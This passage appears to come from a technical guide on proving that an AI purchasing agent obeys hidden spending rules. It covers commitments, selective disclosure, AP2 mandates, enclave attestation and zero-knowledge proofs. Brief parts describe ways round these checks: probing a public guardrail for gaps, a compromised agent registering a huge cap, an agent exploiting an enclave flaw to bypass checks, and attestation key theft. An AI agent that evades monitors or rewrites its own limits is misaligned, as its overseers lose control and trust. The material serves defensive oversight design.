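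Although nobody can read the rules in a public log, observers can see who posts, how often and when, much as they can with encrypted fields. A company that posts one entry for each agent also reveals how many agents it runs.

A repeated hash also reveals that the rule hasn't changed. If the company posts the same c every day, a merchant that worked out the cap in March can see that it still applies in June.

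The company can hide all of this by posting once a day at a fixed time, with a new salt each day even if the rules haven't changed. A year's worth of salts takes up less than six kilobytes. An operator with many agents can combine their commitments in a Merkle tree. Its program hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains, and posts only that value. To show that one agent's commitment is included, the operator reveals that commitment and the neighbouring hash at each level. With 1,024 agents, there are ten neighbouring hashes, which take up 320 bytes.

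### Committing to several files

Binding prevents the company from opening one commitment in two ways, but not from making many commitments. Suppose it publishes 20 commitments on the same day, to files that are identical except for their caps, which run from $50 to $1,000 in steps of $50. If the agent later makes a bad purchase for $640, the company can open the commitment to the $650 cap and argue that the order was within the rules. If it would rather blame the gateway's supplier, it can open the commitment to the $500 cap, which is equally valid.

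The insurer can prevent this by agreeing in advance on where the company will publish its commitments and allowing only one for each version number. Each version can also contain the commitment to the version before it. The company then can't replace version 6 without also changing the commitment to version 7, which the insurer already has. If the company runs the log of commitments, it could show the insurer one list and the auditor another, so the insurer and auditor should compare their lists or use an independent log.

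A company could still give one agent two names and publish a separate, orderly series of commitments under each. The insurance contract should therefore tie the series to something outsiders can observe, such as the agent's payment account. An auditor can also ask the company to open every commitment it published during the year, including those it says it never used, because the company would find it hard to justify nineteen unused rules files.

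The company may also claim to have lost the salt. To prevent this, it can give the auditor the file and the salt on the day it publishes c, so the auditor can check at once that they open the commitment. The contract can treat a commitment that nobody can open as a breach.

### Revealing one rule from a signed file

Opening a salted hash of the whole file reveals every rule. If the company only wants to prove to merchant-a that it is approved, it needs selective disclosure. Fett and colleagues describe a format for this, SD-JWT, which became a proposed internet standard, RFC 9901, in November 2025. It involves an issuer that signs the data, a holder that keeps it and a verifier that checks it. Here the company is the issuer, a program that works alongside the agent is the holder, and the merchant is the verifier. The process has six steps:

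1. The company writes each rule as a short list of a new random salt, the rule's name and its value, such as `["(salt)", "max_usd_per_purchase", 500]`. For an entry in the merchant list, it writes only the salt and the value.
2. It encodes each of these lists as a string of text, called a disclosure, and hashes the string to get a digest.
3. It replaces each rule in the file with the rule's digest.
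4. It signs the file once and gives the holder the signed file and all the disclosures.
5. The holder sends a merchant the signed file with only the disclosures that this merchant should see.
6. The merchant checks the signature, hashes each disclosure and rejects any whose digest is not in the file.

Version 7 might then look like this:

```
{
  "agent": "purchasing-agent",
  "version": 7,
  "exp": 1798761600,
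  "merchants": [
    { "...": "(digest 1)" },
    { "...": "(digest 2)" },
    { "...": "(digest 3)" }
  ],
  "_sd": ["(digest 4)", "(digest 5)", "(digest 6)"]
}
```

The three dots mark a hidden list entry in this format, and "exp" is an expiry time, here the start of 2027. Digests 4 to 6 stand for the cap, the approval threshold and the ban on sharing credentials. The company has to put them in an order that doesn't depend on the original file, for example by sorting them. If the holder sends merchant-a the disclosure for digest 1, merchant-a gets signed evidence that it is approved, without learning the other two names or the cap.

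Every rule needs its own salt. Guessing an unsalted hash of the whole file took up to 1.3 trillion attempts, because the fraudster had to guess every rule correctly at once. With a separate unsalted digest for each rule, the fraudster needs at most 1,000 guesses for the cap, 1,000 for the threshold and 200 for the merchants. If the company used one salt for the whole file, merchant-a would receive that salt with its own disclosure and could find the cap just as easily.

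An agent that hides a restriction appears to have more authority than it has. Hiding personal details usually doesn't carry this risk, since someone who hides their birthdate from a shop just can't prove their age. Suppose merchant-a has agreed to refuse orders above a set threshold unless a person approves them. If the holder withholds the $300 threshold, merchant-a has no reason to question an order for $420.

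Fett and colleagues forbid issuers from letting holders hide anything critical to the file's validity, such as its expiry time, and require verifiers to check that everything they need is present. The IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), a draft format for signed agent constraints, also makes the validity period one of its three mandatory parts. The company should go further and let the holder hide a rule from a merchant only if the merchant isn't expected to enforce it.

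A signature also makes leaks worse, because a merchant that holds a signed disclosure can prove the cap to its competitors, while one that guessed it can only pass on a rumour. The format has an optional feature called key binding, in which the holder signs each presentation with its own key and names the intended recipient. This stops merchant-a from reusing the file to pose as the agent at a merchant that demands key binding, but merchant-a can still show others what it received. The company should therefore never send merchants the cap in this form.

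### Decoys and repeated digests

Merchant-a can count the digests in the file, so it can see that the company has three approved merchants. If there were only one, it would know that it had no competition. The company can hide the number by adding decoy digests, which are hashes of random numbers rather than rules. A merchant can't tell a decoy from a real entry whose disclosure it hasn't received.

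The total number of entries should stay constant, because if the company always added exactly five decoys, merchant-a would still notice when the list grew from eight entries to nine. With three real entries, filling the list to 20 takes 17 decoys, or about 900 bytes before encoding. If a ban applies to only some agents, the other agents' files need a decoy in its place. Otherwise, a reader could tell from the number of digests which agents have the ban.

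The format always hides a rule's name along with its value, but it doesn't hide the names of visible containers. Anyone who sees the file above knows it contains a list called "merchants". To hide that name, the company can put the whole list behind another digest, and the holder then has to send merchant-a two disclosures, one for the list and one for its entry.

If merchant-a and merchant-b receive the same signed file, they can also compare signatures and learn that they are dealing with the same agent, even if neither has seen any of the rules. Fett and colleagues suggest issuing a batch of copies, each with new salts and a new holder key, and giving every merchant a different copy. The company would also have to round or randomise the times in the file, since a shared issue time of 09:14:07 would link the copies too.

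Batches don't help the purchasing agent much, because the merchants all deliver to the same address. They matter more for an agent that buys for private individuals who don't want shops to build profiles of them. New salts for each version are still useful, because otherwise a merchant with versions 7 and 8 could see exactly how many rules had changed and whether its own entry was among them.

### Who sees the limit in AP2

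AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, uses SD-JWT to control what an agent may spend. Google contributed it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it further. Version 0.2 added purchases made without the user present, but The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that the version number still marks AP2 as a pre-release. The project's own samples use mock payment providers. AP2 is therefore a detailed published design, but it offers little evidence yet of how well hidden limits work in real transactions.

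In AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the company approves an "open" mandate in advance, which includes the agent's public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact order and presents both mandates. The verifier checks the signatures and tests the order against each condition in the open mandate. If the verifier doesn't recognise a condition, the check must fail.

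AP2 requires selective disclosure for these conditions and a salt in every digest, and makes decoys optional. The agent must reveal only what it needs to prove its authority, but version 0.2 leaves developers to work out which disclosures each order needs. A manipulated agent might reveal everything, so an ordinary program should choose the disclosures instead of the model.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two conditions for the document the merchant receives, one limiting which merchants may sell and the other limiting which items they may sell. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the amount limit, along with other conditions.

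| Party | What it checks | Does it see the amount limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The Checkout Mandate | No |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | The Payment Mandate | Yes |
| Payment network, if involved | The Payment Mandate | Yes |
| Merchant's payment processor | The Payment Mandate or a payment credential tied to it | Only if it receives the open mandate |

Of these payment conditions, AP2 marks only the entries in the payee and payment-instrument lists as hideable, not the amount limit. In its worked example, a wallet that opens the mandate reads a $200 limit for a $199 purchase. Under AP2, the company can therefore hide its $500 cap from merchants, but not from a wallet that has to enforce it.

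An agent can safely hide the allowlist entries that AP2 lets it hide, because withholding them can only reduce its own authority. A merchant must find itself among the revealed entries, and if the agent reveals none, the condition fails.

A merchant that is also the payment processor or credential provider could still see the limit. Using a separate processor doesn't entirely remove the risk, because the payment credential passes through the merchant to reach the processor. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* suggests that this credential could contain the closed mandate, which shows only the price. If a developer also included the open mandate, the merchant could read the limit unless the credential was encrypted.

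AP2 defines no condition for the $300 approval threshold, and a custom one would fail at any wallet that didn't recognise it. The company can get the same effect by signing open mandates for at most $300 and having a person approve each larger order directly. It can also sign a separate short-lived mandate for each task's budget, so the wallet never receives the $500 cap.

Developers should check the units too. AP2 defines the amount limit in whole cents, but one of its short examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that used the wrong unit would set the cap 100 times too high or too low.

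AP2 also has to prevent wallets from guessing what the user bought. The Payment Mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, and a shopping basket can be as easy to guess as a spending cap. AP2 uses the randomness in the merchant's signature as the salt. If the merchant's signature scheme always produces the same signature for the same text, the merchant has to add a salt.

Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the wider purchase process, a merchant that has agreed with a buyer's platform to use AP2 may not complete an order without a Checkout Mandate. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing a framework through which parties to a card payment could find out what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). An operator that relies on hiding its limit from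 merchants will need to check whether merchants count as parties under that framework.

### Proving that a name is not on the list

Selective disclosure can prove that merchant-a is on the list, but proving that another firm is not on it is harder. The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into addresses, illustrates the difficulty. An extension called DNSSEC signs DNS answers so that attackers can't forge them. The server also has to sign answers saying that a name doesn't exist, or an attacker could make a real website appear not to exist.

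Nobody can sign a separate denial in advance for every name that doesn't exist, so DNSSEC servers sign the gaps between existing names. With the original method, NSEC, a reply might show that nothing exists between "login" and "payroll". This proves that "mail" doesn't exist, but it also reveals two names that do. An outsider can then ask about a name just after "payroll" and continue until they have the entire list. If a company used this method to prove that a firm was not an approved supplier, each proof would reveal two suppliers that were.

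NSEC3 replaced the names in these replies with hashes. *NSEC3 Hash Breaking* (Wander, 2014) describes a two-stage attack. Wander first collected 345,000 hashes from .com by asking for random names that didn't exist, hashing each name beforehand to skip questions whose answers he already had. He then used a graphics card to hash likely names and look for matches. In *Taking the DNS for a Walk; NSEC3 Prevalence and Recoverability*, Mitchell recovered 44% of the names in the 20,000 most popular zones that use NSEC3. The others were presumably harder to guess, but if a list of suppliers were drawn from 200 known firms, an attacker could try every name.

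NSEC3 allows a salt, but the salt must be public because anyone checking a denial needs it to compute the hash. It also allows extra rounds of hashing to slow attackers down. Current guidance, which Daniluk summarises, rules out extra rounds and advises against a salt. Graphics cards can break the hashes anyway, and extra rounds make a known denial-of-service attack worse. The guidance also recommends plain NSEC for sites that don't need what NSEC3 adds.

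Goldberg, Naor and colleagues (2014), in *NSEC5*, traced the weakness to the proofs themselves. They proved that a DNSSEC server must perform public-key cryptography while answering queries if it is to both protect its answers from forgery on the network and keep its list of names private, so signing everything in advance is not enough. Their proposed replacement, NSEC5, uses a keyed function instead of the plain hash. Huque, Včelák and colleagues (2017), in *NSEC5*, describe a later design in which only the holder of a secret key can compute the value for a name, but anyone can check it. An attacker then has to ask the server about every guess instead of testing billions of names offline.

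For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be an online service that gives a signed yes or no when asked whether a firm is approved. The service would not protect a short list well, since a competitor could ask about all 200 suppliers in an afternoon. The company would have to limit questions or require a login.

The comparison with DNSSEC is limited because a public DNS server has to answer strangers about any name they choose, and the company doesn't. The company can tell each merchant only that merchant's own status, keep its salts secret and issue no denials. So the result of Goldberg and colleagues doesn't rule out commitments or SD-JWT, which prove only what is in the file. The problem would return if, for example, customers wanted proof that a particular sanctioned firm was not among the approved merchants. A private check by an auditor would then be simpler than a public service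 that signs denials.

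## Proving that an action obeyed the rules

Opening a commitment shows the insurer which rules the company had declared for that day, but not whether a particular order obeyed them. Suppose the agent paid merchant-b $420 for printer cartridges, with a person's approval, and the company says the purchase complied with version 7.

The company can support this claim with a decision record that anyone can recompute, a statement signed by isolated hardware, or a zero-knowledge proof. A recomputable record reveals the rules to everyone who checks it. The other two methods can keep the rules hidden, but they require the insurer to trust a chip maker or cryptography that few people can review.

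### A decision record that anyone can recompute

The Agent Authorization Envelope, proposed in 2026 by Kroehl of the company CryptoKRI, includes a detailed format for such a record. The IETF lists it as an individual draft, so it is not a standard.

In the September version of the IETF draft, an operator can write its rules as grants. Each grant covers one type of action, sets conditions on it, and specifies whether the checking program should allow the action, hold it for a decision or forbid it. A condition can require only that a text match exactly, that it appear in a list, or that a whole number lie within a range. Kroehl keeps the language this small so that two programs always reach the same result.

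The company would need two grants for purchases from its three merchants. One allows amounts up to 30,000 cents, and the other holds amounts from 30,001 to 50,000 cents for approval. The $420 order (42,000 cents) is too large for the first grant but meets every condition of the second, so the program returns PENDING. A reviewer then signs a statement approving this one order. The program accepts the signature only if the rules contain the reviewer's public key.

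The record must list every condition that the program tested. For this order, it would include entries like these:

```
{ "predicate": "enum", "field": "merchant",
  "value": "merchant-b",
  "bound": ["merchant-a", "merchant-b", "merchant-c"],
  "result": "PASS" },
{ "predicate": "range", "field": "amount",
  "value": 42000,
  "bound": { "lo": 0, "hi": 30000 },
  "result": "FAIL" },
{ "predicate": "range", "field": "amount",
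  "value": 42000,
  "bound": { "lo": 30001, "hi": 50000 },
  "result": "PASS" }
```

To check the record, the insurer runs its own copy of the program on the same rules and the same order, and hashes the result. This hash must match the company's. Kroehl published 26 test cases for this part of the draft, and a separately written program reproduced every hash.

These three entries reveal the merchant list, the approval threshold and the cap. In section 7.8 of the IETF draft, Kroehl acknowledges that the list of tested conditions makes a verdict checkable but also discloses the tested values and limits to everyone who holds the record. He writes that "this revision does not offer both" checkability and secrecy. For a smaller order, such as a $250 purchase, the program would stop at the first grant, so the record would include the merchant list and the threshold but not the cap.

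Deleting the entries before sharing the record wouldn't solve this, because the insurer could no longer recompute the hash, and the record would still contain an unsalted hash of the rules, which a fraudster could use to test guesses about them. The draft therefore forbids whoever checks the order from passing a record with protected values to anyone not already entitled to them. It mentions replacing the values with commitments as future work, but doesn't define how.

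The insurer can check the company's calculation by repeating it, but it has to trust that the order details are true and that the gateway acted on the verdict. The record also contains no time, because two programs running at different times must produce the same hash. The company could write a record that passes this check a year after the order. If each record includes the hash of the one before, and the company sends the insurer the latest hash every evening, the company can't add or change earlier records unnoticed.

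This method's main drawback is the disclosure it requires. The draft gives no timings, but a computer can check two short grants almost instantly. Even the largest set of rules that every checking program must support needs at most about 8.4 million text comparisons per order.

### A statement signed by hardware

An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates, so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change what runs there. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes how to use one to prove that a public safety filter, or guardrail, checked an agent's response:

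1. The hardware loads the public program that contains the guardrail and hashes it. This hash, the measurement m, identifies the exact program.
2. The program loads the developer's agent, which stays private.
3. A user sends a request x. The program runs the agent, applies the guardrail and returns a response r.
4. The hardware signs a document that contains m and Hash(x, r).
5. The user checks the signature, works out the expected m from the public code, and hashes x and r to confirm that the document belongs to this response.

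The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They then changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 trials and the response in another 100. The user's checks detected every change. The trials tested whether the software worked as designed but didn't test whether the hardware could resist an attack.

The enclave increased running times by 34% on average, and by 25% to 38% depending on the task. Signing the document took another 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. These delays hardly matter for an order that waits two hours for a person.

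The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one at $0.0104, mainly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, so at 200 orders a month, the company would pay about 70 cents per order for the enclave. It could probably use a smaller machine if it put only the gateway in the enclave and ran the agent elsewhere. This would also be safer, since an agent inside the enclave might exploit a flaw in the program to bypass the checks.

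The guardrail has to be public so that users can calculate the expected measurement. This also lets a dishonest developer study it in private and look for harmful responses that it lets through. In the researchers' tests, one guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and they warn that proving a guardrail was used doesn't prove safety. The company's gateway is less vulnerable to this kind of study, because changing the wording can't make $640 less than $500.

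### Loading the rules as a secret input

In the OpenClaw experiment, the agent was secret and the guardrail's settings were public. The company wants the reverse, a public checking program with secret rules. It can't include the rules in the measured program, because the insurer would need to read them to calculate the expected measurement. The program has to load the rules after measurement, as the OpenClaw system did with the agent.

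The attestation would then show that a known program had allowed the $420 order under some rules file, but not which file. A company could load a file with a $50,000 cap without changing the measurement.

To close this gap, the program can compute the salted hash c of whatever rules it loads and have the hardware sign Hash(x, r, c). The insurer can read the public code to confirm that the program always does this, then compare c with the commitment in the company's signed statement for that day. If they match, the insurer knows that the program applied the declared rules to this order, without having seen the rules. The program can also check the reviewer's signature, so the same document covers the approval.

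The enclave still needs a safe way to receive the rules. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI systems on protected processors, handles this with a separate service that also runs in protected hardware. The user first checks the service's attestation and gives the service a policy. When the protected machine starts, the service checks the machine's attestation against that policy before sending the configuration and decryption keys.

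The insurer has to trust the chip maker and whoever runs the machine, and recent attacks show that this trust can be misplaced. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. The stolen keys also let an attacker run AI programs without the protection that Nvidia's chips are supposed to give them. Someone who has a chip's attestation key can sign a statement that a program ran when it did not.

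TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, which a merchant is unlikely to have. But the insurer mainly needs protection against the company itself, and if the gateway runs on the company's own server, the company has both the access and a motive. The insurer should therefore insist that an independent cloud provider run the gateway.

Physical security isn't always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. As the title implies, a machine can prove that its firmware is up to date and still be insecure. An insurer that relies on attestation should list the processors it accepts and plan how to drop one after an attack like this.

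### Turning a rule into a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets the insurer check the purchase without trusting a chip. For the spending cap, the company has to prove this statement:

"I know a cap L and a random value r that open the commitment C, and 420 is at most L."

| Input | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| The amount, 420 | Company and insurer |
| The commitment, C | Company and insurer |
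| The cap, L = 500 | Company only |
| The random value, r | Company only |

The company first turns the rule into a circuit, which here means a list of equations that use only addition and multiplication. These equations can't directly express "at most", so a cap is usually checked by subtracting the amount from the cap and showing that the result is not negative. The difference is 80, or 1010000 in binary. The circuit checks that each binary digit b is 0 or 1, using the equation b × (b − 1) = 0, and that the digits, multiplied by their place values, add up to the difference.

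This works because arithmetic in these circuits wraps around, like the hours on a clock, at a prime number with more than 70 digits. An order for $640 would give a difference of −140, which wraps around to an enormous number. If the circuit allows only 32 binary digits, that number doesn't fit, so the company can't produce a proof.

Gabbay gives a general method for combining rules, in which a true statement has the value 0 and a false one has a positive value. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of such values is zero only if every part is zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any part is zero. The company's rules for a purchase then become:

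(amount within cap) + (merchant on list) + (amount within threshold) × (person approved)

For the $420 order with approval, this comes to 0 + 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the order complies. Without approval, it comes to 0 + 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. A $640 order fails even with approval, because the first part is 1.

The "or" also helps hide the threshold. If the company proved "within the threshold" for small orders and showed an approval for large ones, the insurer could soon work out the threshold. With a single proof that at least one of the two conditions holds, the insurer can't tell which.

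The last step turns the circuit into a proof. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* includes a small example of the underlying idea. The prover knows a secret, 7, and has published 13, which is the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 23. To prove that it knows the secret, it takes these steps:

1. It picks a random number, 3, and sends 2^3 = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 5.
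3. The prover computes 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. (It can use 11 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.)
4. The verifier checks that 2^5 and 8 × 13^5 leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 9.

The random 3 hides the secret in the prover's answer. Someone who knew the challenge in advance could fake the exchange without the secret, so the exchange reveals nothing about the secret, and the challenge must be unpredictable. Real systems use numbers far too large to search and replace the verifier's challenge with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. If the hash includes the order number, nobody can reuse the proof for another order.

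The commitment for such a proof usually has a different form from a salted hash, so that the circuit doesn't have to repeat the whole hash calculation. A Pedersen commitment to the cap is:

C = L × G + r × H

G and H are fixed public points on a mathematical curve. Points on the curve can be added, but nobody can feasibly work back from C to L. The insurer can subtract 420 × G from C without the company's help, which gives a commitment to the difference, 80. The company then only has to prove that this hidden difference has at most 32 binary digits.

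The number of binary digits affects what the proof reveals. With an 8-digit proof, the difference could be at most 255, so the insurer would learn that the cap was between $420 and $675. With 32 digits, the upper limit is over $4 billion, which is too high to be useful to the insurer.

### What existing systems hide and how fast they are

Adapala and Alugubelly (2025), in *The Aegis Protocol*, proposed compiling an agent's policy into a circuit and using a system called Halo2 to prove that the agent complied. Their example policy compares an agent's clearance, from 1 to 4, with the classification of the data it wants to use. The rule is public, and the proof hides the agent's internal state. They report a median proving time of 2.79 seconds, but they didn't run the cryptography. Their simulation drew each time from a distribution they had set to a median of about 2.79 seconds. In the same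 simulation, none of 20,000 attacks succeeded, but the simulated attackers never changed their approach.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* reports measurements from working software. In its main example, a trading agent proves that a client's $7.35 million order is within a public cap of $10 million without revealing the amount. A 32-digit proof was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check on one ordinary processor. These figures are for one range check, but hiding the amount takes two, because the prover must also show that the amount isn't negative. The company's $420 proof needs only one, because the insurer knows the amount.

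The software also rejected altered proofs, proofs copied from another order and proofs made for an older version of the rule. All 2,000 random attempts at forgery in the tests failed.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a third system, which hides an agent's planned actions and the private attributes that entitle it to carry them out. The policy is built into the circuit, so changing the policy means compiling a new circuit. Producing a proof took 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309, but both times include starting the software from scratch, so they are hard to compare with the gateway's.

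| System | Rule | What the proof hides | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapala and Alugubelly | Public | Agent's internal state | 2.79 s (simulated) | Not given | Not given |
| *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* | Public | Amount of the order | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | Fixed in the circuit | Agent's attributes and plan | 352 ms | 309 ms | 805 bytes |

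All three systems hide the data and either leave the rule public or build it into the circuit, while the company wants to hide the rule and can reveal the order. The difference is small when the rule is a single number. The gateway subtracts a hidden amount from a public cap, and the same mathematics works if the company hides the cap and reveals the amount.

Hiding a whole rules file takes more work. The company could publish a circuit with blanks for a cap, a threshold and up to 20 merchants, and supply the values as private inputs. Outsiders would see what kinds of rules the company has but not the values. None of the measurements from the three systems covers a circuit like this, so the company would have to test its speed.

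### Choosing a method for the $420 purchase

| | Recomputable record | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insurer sees | The order and all the rules | The order, the program's code and a commitment to the rules | The order, the circuit and a commitment to the rules |
| Whom or what it must trust | Whoever supplied the order details | The same, plus the chip maker, the machine's operator and the program | The same as for the record, plus the circuit and the cryptography |
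| Cost | Almost no computing | About $140 a month in the published test | Milliseconds per number, plus specialist design work |

If the insurer has agreed to keep the rules confidential, the recomputable record is the best choice, because it takes little computation and lets the insurer see exactly why the order passed. A zero-knowledge proof suits someone who must not learn the cap, such as a supplier checking that an order was within the agent's authority. Attested hardware is better for long or frequently changing rules, because developers can write them in an ordinary programming language and don't need a new circuit for each change.

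### A valid proof about an empty rule

A proof that $420 is within a hidden cap is just as valid if the cap is $50 million. As Gabbay notes, such a proof doesn't show that anyone chose the policy wisely.

The same problem can arise inside a company. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* considers an agent that an attacker has taken over. If agents could define their own rules, the compromised agent could register a huge cap and comply with it. The gateway therefore accepts only rules signed by a separate governance team. This protects the company from its agent, but it doesn't protect the insurer from the company, because the governance team works for the company.

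The insurer can ask for proof that the hidden cap is at most $1,000. With a Pedersen commitment C to the cap, the insurer can compute 1,000 × G − C, which is a commitment to the gap between $1,000 and the cap. The company then proves that this gap isn't negative, which it needs to do only once for each version of the rules. From this and the $420 proof, the insurer knows that the cap is between $420 and $1,000, which is enough to price the risk without learning the exact figure.

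With attested hardware, the public program can instead reject any rules file that has a cap above $1,000, a threshold above $400 or more than 20 merchants. The insurer reads these limits in the code and knows from the measurement that the program applied them.

An error in the circuit can have the same effect as an empty rule. If a programmer forgets to limit the difference to 32 binary digits, the circuit accepts the enormous number from the $640 order, and every order passes. Adapala and Alugubelly warn that a badly formed circuit could hide non-compliance, and they recommend open audits. The company can safely publish its circuit for these audits if the figures are private inputs.

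In some proof systems, the insurer must also check how the company created the keys. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández used Groth16, which needs a one-time setup for each circuit. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the setup can forge proofs, so the company shouldn't run it alone. The insurer also receives a short key instead of the circuit itself, so it must confirm that the key came from the circuit the experts reviewed. Halo2 and the proof system in the gateway don't need a secret setup.

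Limits like these cover only the weaknesses the insurer thinks of, so somebody still has to read the rules to judge whether they are adequate.

### False information about the order

A proof that $420 is within the cap doesn't show that the agent paid $420. If merchant-b charged $640, the company could enter $420 and still get a valid proof. Recomputable records and attestations have the same weakness, because each depends on the order details the program receives.

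When the insurer is allowed to see the amount, it can compare the proof with a receipt signed by the payment provider. The provider is a better source than the merchant, who might be part of a fraud.

Proving that an action obeyed the rules is harder if the amount must stay hidden. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies proofs that depend on an outside source, such as a laboratory test or a person's judgement. It proves that no method can keep the private data hidden for every check of this kind, even if the verifier has plenty of computing time.

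The argument uses a huge table of random zeros and ones with one row for each possible secret. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros. A dishonest prover can pick any row, pretend it is all zeros and send exactly the messages an honest prover would send. The verifier can catch the lie only by looking up that row in the real table, which requires learning the row's position, which is the secret.

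Despite this result, a private check is still possible if the source signs its answers. The payment provider could sign a statement that merchant-b received a certain amount for a certain order. The company could then prove to the insurer that it holds a valid signature on an amount within the cap. The insurer never sees the amount or contacts the provider, but it has to trust the provider to sign only true statements and protect its signing key.

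If no source will sign the amount, the company can have an enclave read it from its order system. The gateway paper describes a way to tie the enclave's statement to the proof. The statement includes a hash of the commitment to the amount, and the proof's challenge includes a hash of the statement, so nobody can replace one without invalidating the other. So far, the software has run only with a mock signing authority whose secret anyone can derive, so the tests showed that the steps work together but not that the system is secure.

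Even a genuine enclave can receive false data, because it reaches the order system through a computer that the company controls. To prevent this, the connection has to be encrypted all the way into the enclave, and the measured program has to specify which order system it will accept. These measures would not catch a false amount stored in the order system itself.

### Payments that never reach the checker

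The company could produce valid proofs for 200 orders and make seven more payments without any check. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* therefore requires the receiving system to refuse any covered action that arrives without a valid proof. For the purchasing agent, the payment provider is the best place for this check, because the money can't move without the provider. If the provider won't take part, the insurer can compare the list of proofs with the statement for the agent's payment account. A statement with 207 payments and a list of 200 proofs would show that seven payments had no proof.

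The agent might also get approval for one purchase and make another. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that a circuit checks a description of the request when someone creates the proof. It can't control what the agent does afterwards. If merchant-b adds $90 for delivery after the check, the agent pays $510 with a valid proof for $420. The payment provider can prevent this by releasing money only for the exact amount and recipient that the proof covers.

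A merchant might submit the same proof twice. The IETF draft warns that its verdicts don't protect against this, because the same rules and the same order always produce the same verdict. In the system by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, the gateway stores the random number from each accepted request and rejects any later request that repeats one.

None of these checks limits total spending. If the company adds a daily limit, Pedersen commitments make it fairly easy to prove compliance without revealing the amounts. Adding the commitments for two orders gives a commitment to their total, so the insurer can add up the day's commitments and the company can prove that the total is within the limit. The insurer must again compare the number of orders with the payment account, since the company could leave some out.

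### Rules in ordinary language

Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent may buy only what the office reasonably needs. No circuit can reduce "reasonably" to a comparison of numbers. The gateway paper's similar example is whether a message is appropriate for a client. Its system can record what a model received and how it answered, but can't prove that the answer was right.

The company can sometimes replace such a rule with one that a program can check. It could list permitted product categories and limit the monthly quantity of each. This would stop the agent from buying garden furniture, but it would also block an unusual purchase that the office needed.

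A person can also make the judgement and sign it. Using the method of Chiesa and colleagues, the company could then prove, without revealing what the agent bought, that an authorised reviewer had judged the order reasonable. This adds little work for the $420 purchase, which a reviewer already has to approve, but reviewing 200 small orders a month would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

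For those orders, the company could ask a language model to decide. According to the gateway paper, it takes about 15 minutes to generate a zero-knowledge proof that a model with 13 billion parameters calculated its answer correctly. That delay is acceptable for an office supply order but too long for an agent that needs a decision before every step.

Attested hardware is much faster. In the OpenClaw experiment, a guardrail model took about half a second to check a message. But the enclave called that model through an outside provider, so the attestation showed that the program had sent the question and used the answer, but not that the provider had run the right model. To prove that too, the company would have to run the model inside protected hardware.

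The model's instructions can stay secret if the program includes a commitment to them in the signed statement. The insurer would then know that the same instructions applied to every order. A merchant might still persuade the model that the office needs a $290 stapler, so the company should use the model only to refuse orders that the gateway would otherwise allow.

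## Letting auditors, regulators and trading partners read the rules

Someone who understands purchasing has to judge whether $500 is a sensible cap for an office that mostly buys paper. The company can get that judgment without publishing the file by showing different amounts of it to four groups of readers.

| Reader | What the reader sees | Who vouches for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
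| Everyone | General rules and the auditor's published findings | The company, and the auditor for its own findings | The published text is incomplete or out of date |
| Authenticated counterparty | Its own status and what it needs to trade | The company, by signing it | The counterparty passes it on |
| Auditor under a confidentiality agreement | The whole file, the logs and the staff | The auditor, in a signed report | The auditor is too close to the company, leaks the file or reviewed an old version |
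| Regulator | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | The company, which may face penalties for false answers | The regulator never asks |

### What everyone can read

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, including how they should treat instructions from operators and users. Anyone can compare a model's behaviour with it, or argue that a rule in it is wrong. But a company that builds a purchasing agent on an OpenAI model adds its own rules, which the Model Spec doesn't include. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, but not the prompts that other companies write for agents built on Claude.

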